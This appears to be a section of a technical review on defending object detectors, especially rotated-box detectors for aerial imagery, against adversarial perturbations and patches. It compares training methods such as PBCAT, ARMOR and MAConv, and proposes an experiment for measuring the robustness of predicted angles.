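A transformer such as AO2-DETR matches each object to the prediction that fits it best, so if an attack rotates the matched prediction, the match can switch to another that has rotated less. The loss is then a fairly good measure of the best remaining box, but each switch changes the gradient that the attack follows. Keeping the matches from the clean image gives a steadier gradient, but the attack may then rotate one prediction and leave an equally good one unchanged.

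### Which attacks to train on

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, tested which mixture of attacks gives the best protection. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC images perturbed in advance. The OSFD attack distorts a detector's internal features and disrupts both the predicted location and class. EBAD and CAA mainly make detectors assign the wrong class. The table gives the mAP50 of YOLOv3 in per cent, with EBAD at a strength that visibly distorts the images.

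| Fine-tuned on | Clean | OSFD | EBAD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.1 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 69.6 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% CAA | 72.2 | 67.2 | 59.5 | 67.6 |

The best mixture overall, 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD, kept nearly all of OSFD training's protection against OSFD and added 11 points against EBAD. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the different aims of the two attacks. By the same reasoning, including some angle attacks in the mixture could help a rotated-box detector, because neither OSFD nor EBAD targets the angle.

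Mixing clean images into the training set recovered only about 2 points of clean accuracy and made the detector much less robust. It scored 23.0% under OSFD when only a quarter of the training images carried CAA perturbations, compared with 53.0% when all of them did.

These scores are much higher than those of Li, Chen and Hu, but the tests differ. Winter and colleagues perturbed the training images once, whereas the min-max formula requires new perturbations as the weights change. The test perturbations also seem to have been computed on the original detectors. An attacker who computed new ones on the defended detector would probably do more damage. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about how to combine known attacks than about worst-case robustness.

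It also shows why adversarial fine-tuning should be compared with fine-tuning on clean images. Fine-tuning on clean PASCAL VOC images alone raised mAP50 under a weak version of EBAD from 22.0% to 48.7%, because the detector was originally trained on a different dataset. If adversarial fine-tuning were compared only with the original detector, that gain would be wrongly attributed to the defence.

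### Training against patches

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines visible patches with faint perturbations of the whole image. During training, each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. PBCAT places the patch at a random point near the centre of the box, divides it into 64 cells, and keeps the half with the largest average gradients. Pixels in those cells can change by up to 64 levels, and pixels elsewhere by up to 4. The method starts from a robust backbone and uses FreeAT, so training takes about as much computation as usual.

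Li, Zhu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on MS COCO and tested it mainly on detecting people. AdvPatch is a printable patch, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover a person's clothing. The table gives mAP50 in per cent, and the attacks were computed on each defended detector.

| Training | Clean | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
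| Faint perturbations, robust backbone | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training with only plain square patches gave 35.4% under AdvPatch, slightly worse than ordinary training. Adding the faint perturbations raised this to 72.8%, and also choosing cells by their gradients raised it to 77.6%.

PBCAT would need three changes for rotated boxes, one of which is to give the training patches random angles. It already places patches at random positions because a patch at a fixed place in the box would reveal where the box is. A patch aligned with a ship would reveal the ship's angle in the same way.

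The patch size also has to change. PBCAT makes each side of the patch 28% of the box's diagonal. On a ship 100 pixels long and 20 wide, the patch would be 29 pixels across, wider than the ship. In PBCAT's tests, doubling the patch size cut mAP50 under AdvPatch from 78.3% to 63.4%, possibly because large patches destroy too much of the object. Basing the size on the short side of the rotated box would keep the patch within the ship's width.

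Finally, the random positions should follow the rotated box, because many patches placed within a diagonal ship's horizontal box would miss the ship.

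## What robust training has achieved on aerial images

No published study appears to have adversarially trained a rotated-box detector, such as Oriented R-CNN, S²A-Net or RoI Transformer, and then measured its accuracy under attack. The existing aerial results come from horizontal-box detectors or from tests whose box type is unclear. Readers cannot infer the box type from the dataset, because researchers train both kinds of detector on HRSC2016, UCAS-AOD and DOTA.

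MAConv, a modified version of RobustDet, uses the SSD detector, which predicts horizontal boxes even on HRSC2016. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) defends YOLOv3 and the small YOLOv11n, which predict horizontal boxes in their standard forms. *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (Ci, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests its method on DIOR, whose original labels are horizontal. The abstract of *Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images* (2024) does not specify the box type. Chen and Chu ran no detector in *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection*.

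Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* (2021) adds adversarial patch tests on xView, a satellite dataset labelled with horizontal boxes. The next table gives mAP or average precision, in per cent, before and after each defence. The "before" results are from RobustDet for MAConv, from fine-tuning with simulated weather for ARMOR, and from a model with no defence for Armory.

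| Defence | Boxes | Images | Attack and budget | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAConv | horizontal | HRSC2016 | PGD (20 steps, 8 levels), CWA, DAG | 81.0 → about 83 | 10.9–13.5 → 15.4–19.5 |
| ARMOR | horizontal | 843 street images | roof patch, pixel values unrestricted | 100 → 100 | 95 → 97 |
| Armory's defended baseline | horizontal | xView | patches 50 to 100 pixels across | 28.4 → 23.2 | 7.1–19.3 → 9.2–18.4 |
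| Multi-task class-aware training | horizontal labels | DIOR | PGD | no figures in abstract | no figures in abstract |
| Structured adversarial pretraining | not stated in abstract | three datasets | not stated in abstract | no figures in abstract | no figures in abstract |
| Adaptive Defense Pipeline | none | simulation | none computed | – | – |

The Adaptive Defense Pipeline, by Chen and Chu, combines detection probabilities from an optical camera, an infrared camera and a radar, using weights that depend on the weather. It involves no robust training. If the weighted sum reaches 45%, a human operator checks the target. In commercial war-gaming software, the radar found the target in 8 of 10 runs, the infrared camera in 6, the optical camera in 5 and the combination in 9.

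However, Chen and Chu drew each sensor's probability of success at random, from roughly 40% to 60%, instead of computing adversarial images. An unweighted average of their published probabilities also reaches 45% in 9 of the 10 runs, so the weather weights did not change the count. Every run contained a target, so false alarms could not show up.

### Filters that adapt to the image

MAConv (multi-dimensional adversarial convolution) extends RobustDet's image-dependent filters by also adjusting the weight of each input channel, each output channel and each position inside a filter. On HRSC2016, this raised mAP50 under attack by about 4 points and cut trainable parameters from 114.7 million to 41.6 million.

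The full method adds a consistency loss. A decoder reconstructs a clean image from the detector's features, and the loss compares the class probabilities $p$ for the original clean image with the probabilities $q$ for the reconstruction. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which with equal weights is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

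The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. It does not depend on box coordinates, so in a rotated-box detector it would not directly penalize changes in a box's angle caused by a perturbation. Adding a term such as $\sin^2(\theta-\hat\theta)$, which compares the angles predicted on the original and the reconstruction, could penalize those changes without angle labels. This extension is an inference, and nobody appears to have tried it.

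During training, MAConv chooses either a class attack or a location attack for each image, as MTD does. With the consistency loss, it beat RobustDet under four attacks by 4.5 to 5.9 points on HRSC2016, by up to 4.3 points on UCAS-AOD and by 1.3 to 1.6 points on DIOR. But on HRSC2016 it still lost about four fifths of its clean accuracy under attack. The reported 35.87% gain from the consistency loss under DAG appears to be relative, from about 14.3% to 19.5%.

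MAConv's scores under attack may also be too high. Its tests followed the settings of earlier work on robust detectors. Li, Chen and Hu found that the apparent robustness of one such detector, RobustDet, disappeared when they used smaller PGD steps. Like RobustDet, MAConv chooses its filters from the image, so it needs the same test. The existing tests included an attack on the location loss but measured the damage only in mAP50.

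### Training on a few hundred images

A drone operator may have only a few hundred labelled images from the site where the detector will run. Wang and colleagues tried adversarial fine-tuning under these conditions and found that it was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting. They left the fine-tuning scores out of their comparison, so how poorly it performed is unknown.

Their method, ARMOR, uses patches of random noise instead of computed ones. It trains in three phases:

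1. Fine-tune the detector on ordinary images from the site.
2. Turn everything outside the labelled boxes black, and continue training.
3. Add the original images back to the blacked-out ones, and train on both.

Every training image has a random patch in the middle of each box, redrawn every epoch. In the second phase, the detector learns to rely on the car and ignore its surroundings, but it also learns to treat anything that isn't black as a car. The third phase corrects this error.

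Wang and colleagues used 843 images from a stationary camera's video of a side street, training on the first 780 and testing on the last 63. The main test therefore measures robustness at a known site. The attacker computes a single roof patch on the training images and applies it to every car.

The next table shows the effect of adding ARMOR's parts one by one. Confidence is YOLOv3's average score for the true cars, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack computes its patch on the defended detector.

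| Training | Confidence, clean | Confidence, attacked | AP, clean | AP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.11 | 98% | 27% |
| + simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.14 | 100% | 95% |
| + random patches | 0.96 | 0.25 | 100% | 92% |
| + black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.59 | 64% | 30% |
| + mixed backgrounds (full ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.62 | 100% | 97% |

ARMOR gives patched cars much higher detection confidence than fine-tuning with simulated weather does. At the usual confidence threshold of 0.5, the average patched car is detected only with ARMOR. However, the two methods differ by only 2 points in average precision.

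Average precision depends on how the detections rank, not on their absolute scores. At 95%, the fine-tuned detector must still have ranked nearly all the patched cars above its false detections, so a lower threshold would have recovered most of them. On this street, simulated weather was the main reason cars still ranked above false detections. ARMOR's main advantage was keeping the cars' scores above a fixed threshold.

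With three other types of defence, average confidence under attack was only 0.14 to 0.30. One averages predictions over noisy copies of the image, another finds and masks patches, and the third compresses the image. Wang and colleagues computed the attacking patch on the fine-tuned detector without these defences, so an attack that accounted for them might have done more damage.

Wang and colleagues also tested ARMOR against stronger attacks than the one in the table, which started from a patch computed on the undefended detector. Starting from random noise instead cut ARMOR's confidence from 0.62 to 0.48, just below the detection threshold. Confidence fell to 0.52 when the patch was optimized to lower the average score of all detections instead of the highest score. Wang and colleagues appear to have tested these changes separately, so an attack that combined them might be stronger.

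ARMOR also helped in other settings:

| Test | Confidence, fine-tuned | Confidence, ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Drone over a car park, patch computed on the defended detector | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv11n, patch computed on YOLOv3 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Printed patch on a real car | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Printed patch on a moving toy car | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The car park has its own training set, drawn from 541 images. The tests with printed patches and on YOLOv11n use transfer attacks, so they do not show what an attacker with access to the defended detector could achieve.

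Wang and colleagues attribute ARMOR's robustness to simpler internal features, which vary in fewer independent directions. But the difference they found is too small to explain much. They estimate 1.64 independent directions for ARMOR and 1.74 for the undefended detector, both with a standard deviation of more than 0.5.

None of the attacks on ARMOR targeted the box coordinates. The study reports neither mAP75 nor location errors, so it provides no evidence about whether the defence keeps boxes accurate.

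Adapting ARMOR to rotated boxes would raise a new problem. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills only 41% of its horizontal box when it stands at 45 degrees, so blacking out everything outside that box leaves a lot of road. A rotated mask would remove the road, but the detector could infer the car's angle from the edge of the black area. The third phase might correct this, as it corrected the false detections. A circular mask around each object would hide the angle but leave more background.

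### Robust pretraining and class-aware training

*Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* introduces adversarial perturbations earlier, during pretraining. Before learning to detect objects, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of the perturbed images, a task that needs no labels. The paper's abstract reports higher clean accuracy and robustness than earlier pretraining methods, whether or not adversarial fine-tuning follows.

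Zhang's (2024) thesis, *Deep learning for object detection in remote sensing imagery*, presents the same approach as a way to avoid the heavy computation and memory use of adversarial fine-tuning. Another chapter develops a transformer that represents angles explicitly, but that doesn't show that the robustness tests used rotated boxes.

This kind of pretraining might suit rotated boxes better than ImageNet classification does, because a network can classify a ship without using its direction but needs that direction to fill in the ship's missing half. A test with horizontal boxes could only partly show whether the features keep this directional information under attack.

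Ci and colleagues use a more conventional form of adversarial training. They compute perturbations against the class, box-regression and confidence losses, and balance the training across classes. In the abstract, they report substantial gains in mAP under PGD and better resistance to white-box and black-box attacks.

It is unclear whether the elaborate loss contributes anything. On PASCAL VOC, Li, Chen and Hu found that both MTD and class-wise training did about as well as training against the plain total loss. Aerial scenes are more crowded and their classes less balanced, so the result could differ on DIOR. Showing that the elaborate loss helps there would require comparing it with total-loss training under the same attack, not just with an undefended detector.

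### The cost in clean accuracy

In the original MTD tests on ground-level photographs, SSD lost 24 points of clean mAP50. The measured losses on aerial images are smaller, but so are most of the robustness gains.

MAConv's consistency loss lowered clean mAP by about 3% on HRSC2016. On xView, Armory's defended detector had a clean mAP 5 points lower than the undefended detector's, a drop of nearly a fifth. It scored higher than the undefended detector in only two of six patch tests, by about 2 points each time. With 100 test images, such small differences could be noise. The defence also may not involve training.

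ARMOR lowered average confidence on clean street images from 0.96 to 0.92 and left average precision at 100%. The drop was much larger on images unlike the training data, which a clean test at the training site would not have shown. With moving toy cars and no patch, the fine-tuned detector's confidence was 0.95 and ARMOR's was 0.65. Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR relies so heavily on the car's appearance that motion blur affects it more.

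*Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* argues that accuracy and robustness can rise together. This is plausible when the original detector fits its data poorly. In the ARMOR tests, fine-tuning with simulated weather, without any defence, raised confidence on clean images from 0.83 to 0.96 and confidence under the transfer patch from 0.14 to 0.36. Pretraining on aerial images could also improve both simply because the learned features suit such images. Repeating the pretraining without perturbations would separate this effect from that of the perturbations.

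A method that appears to avoid the cost also needs an especially strong attack test, because RobustDet had looked like such a method too.

### What horizontal boxes can show about the angle

Results from horizontal-box detectors are useful evidence about how well robust training protects class scores. Attacks on the class scores alone can stop Oriented R-CNN from detecting objects, so training that protects those scores should make a rotated-box detector more robust. The two kinds of detector also often share a backbone design.

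The evidence about angles is much weaker. The horizontal box around an object of length $w$ and width $h$, at an angle $\theta$ to the image edges, has sides

$$W=w|\cos\theta|+h|\sin\theta|,\qquad H=w|\sin\theta|+h|\cos\theta|.$$

The horizontal box enclosing a ship has the same width and height whether the ship lies at $\theta$ or $-\theta$. If a perturbation made a ship at 45 degrees look as if it lay at −45 degrees, a horizontal-box detector could still output a perfect box. For a ship with an aspect ratio of 5, the rotated box would have an IoU of only 0.11 with the true box.

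For smaller turns, the comparison depends on the ship's direction. The next table gives the IoU, calculated from the geometry, between the correct box and the box after a turn for a ship 100 pixels long and 20 pixels wide.

| Ship's true angle | Turn | IoU of horizontal boxes | IoU of rotated boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 16° | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 45° | 10° | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 45° | 90° | 1.00 | 0.11 |

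A horizontal-box detector that stays accurate on ships parallel to the image edges must therefore keep some information about their direction. For diagonal ships, it could lose much more of that information without visibly affecting its score. Even if the features remain accurate, the part of a rotated-box detector that converts them into an angle could still be vulnerable. Tests on a horizontal-box detector can't reveal this because it has no such part.

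### An experiment on rotated boxes

Researchers could test this directly by training on DOTA's training images alone and attacking the validation images. HRSC2016 would make a good second dataset because it contains only ships, and Xie and colleagues measured a clean mAP of 96.50% on it with Oriented R-CNN.

Most of the runs should use one detector, to isolate the effect of the angle loss. Rotated RetinaNet is simple enough to train with three losses: smooth L1 on the raw angle difference, a periodic loss, and KL divergence. Each version would be trained in four ways: on clean images, against attacks on the total loss, against attacks on the class loss, and against attacks on the class, location and angle losses in turn. The angle attack would raise $\sin^2\Delta$ whichever loss the detector is trained with.

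Training a version without an angle output on horizontal boxes around the same objects would test whether findings from horizontal-box detectors apply to rotated-box detectors. Testing Oriented R-CNN and the transformer AO2-DETR would show whether the results hold for other designs. Every run should start from the same kind of robust backbone. Li, Chen and Hu suggest RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained classifiers, as a source of weights.

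The table estimates the cost, counting one ordinary training run as 1 and each adversarial run with $K$ PGD steps as $K+1$.

| Detector | Angle losses | Kinds of training | Runs | Cost, $K=3$ | Cost, $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated RetinaNet | 3 | 4 | 12 | 39 | 102 |
| RetinaNet, horizontal boxes | – | clean, total loss | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Oriented R-CNN | its own | clean, total loss | 2 | 5 | 12 |
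| AO2-DETR | its own | clean, total loss | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | | | 18 | 54 | 138 |

With three-step attacks, three repetitions with different random seeds would take about as much computing as 162 ordinary training runs. With ten steps, which Chen and colleagues used for class-wise training, they would take about as much as 414. A laboratory with less computing power could start with the periodic and KL losses and leave out AO2-DETR.

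The training budget, the most an attack may change each pixel value, could be 4 levels, with tests at 1, 2, 4 and 8. Testing at 1 is useful because even one-level changes badly damage an undefended Oriented R-CNN. Each test attack should take at least 50 steps, none larger than a quarter of the budget, and try several random starts, since ARMOR's results show that the starting point matters.

Each trained detector should face new attacks computed on that detector:

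- PGD on the class loss, and PGD on the total loss.
- PGD on the angle alone, with penalties for changing the class score, centre or size.
- PGD towards a false angle 12 degrees from the true one, which for ships would pass an mAP50 check.
- LGP, the attack from Li and colleagues, with 50 candidates per object selected by IoU instead of 5, and with a limit on the change to each pixel.

Dai's box deformation would also test width and height. *Task-Specific Importance-Awareness Matters* (2024) extends a targeted attack to rotated-box detection. That attack could serve as an independent check, since a defence may be tuned too closely to PGD. Perturbations computed on the other detectors would show whether the white-box attacks are strong enough.

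Winter and colleagues score location and class errors separately, and this experiment needs a third score for the angle. The evaluator would pair each object's boxes from before and after the attack, regardless of their IoU, and record how far the box rotated. If no box remains near the object, it counts as hidden and gets no angle score. The evaluator must report the number of hidden objects alongside the average rotation, because a detector could otherwise improve its angle score by missing the objects whose boxes would have rotated most.

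mAP50 and mAP75 would still be needed for comparison with other work. The angle results should be split by aspect ratio, at least into nearly square objects, moderately long ones and ships. For nearly square objects, errors should repeat every 90 degrees, so that swapping the two sides doesn't count as a turn. Planes need separate treatment if the labels give their true direction, because their boxes are nearly square but their heading matters.

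Suppose training against the total loss raised Rotated RetinaNet's mAP50 under a class attack from 10% to 35%, but the angle attack still rotated the predicted boxes for ships by 12 degrees. The gain seen on horizontal boxes would then have carried over to finding ships but not to measuring their direction. If training against the class loss reduced this rotation as much as training that included the angle, the existing training methods would be enough. If the KL version protected ships but the boxes for planes were still easy to rotate, the likely cause would be that the KL loss gives no angle gradient for square boxes.

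A pilot study would need only two training runs of Oriented R-CNN, both starting from the same robust backbone, one on clean images and one using FreeAT against the total loss. FreeAT takes about as much compute as ordinary training, so most of the extra work would be writing the angle attack and pairing the boxes.
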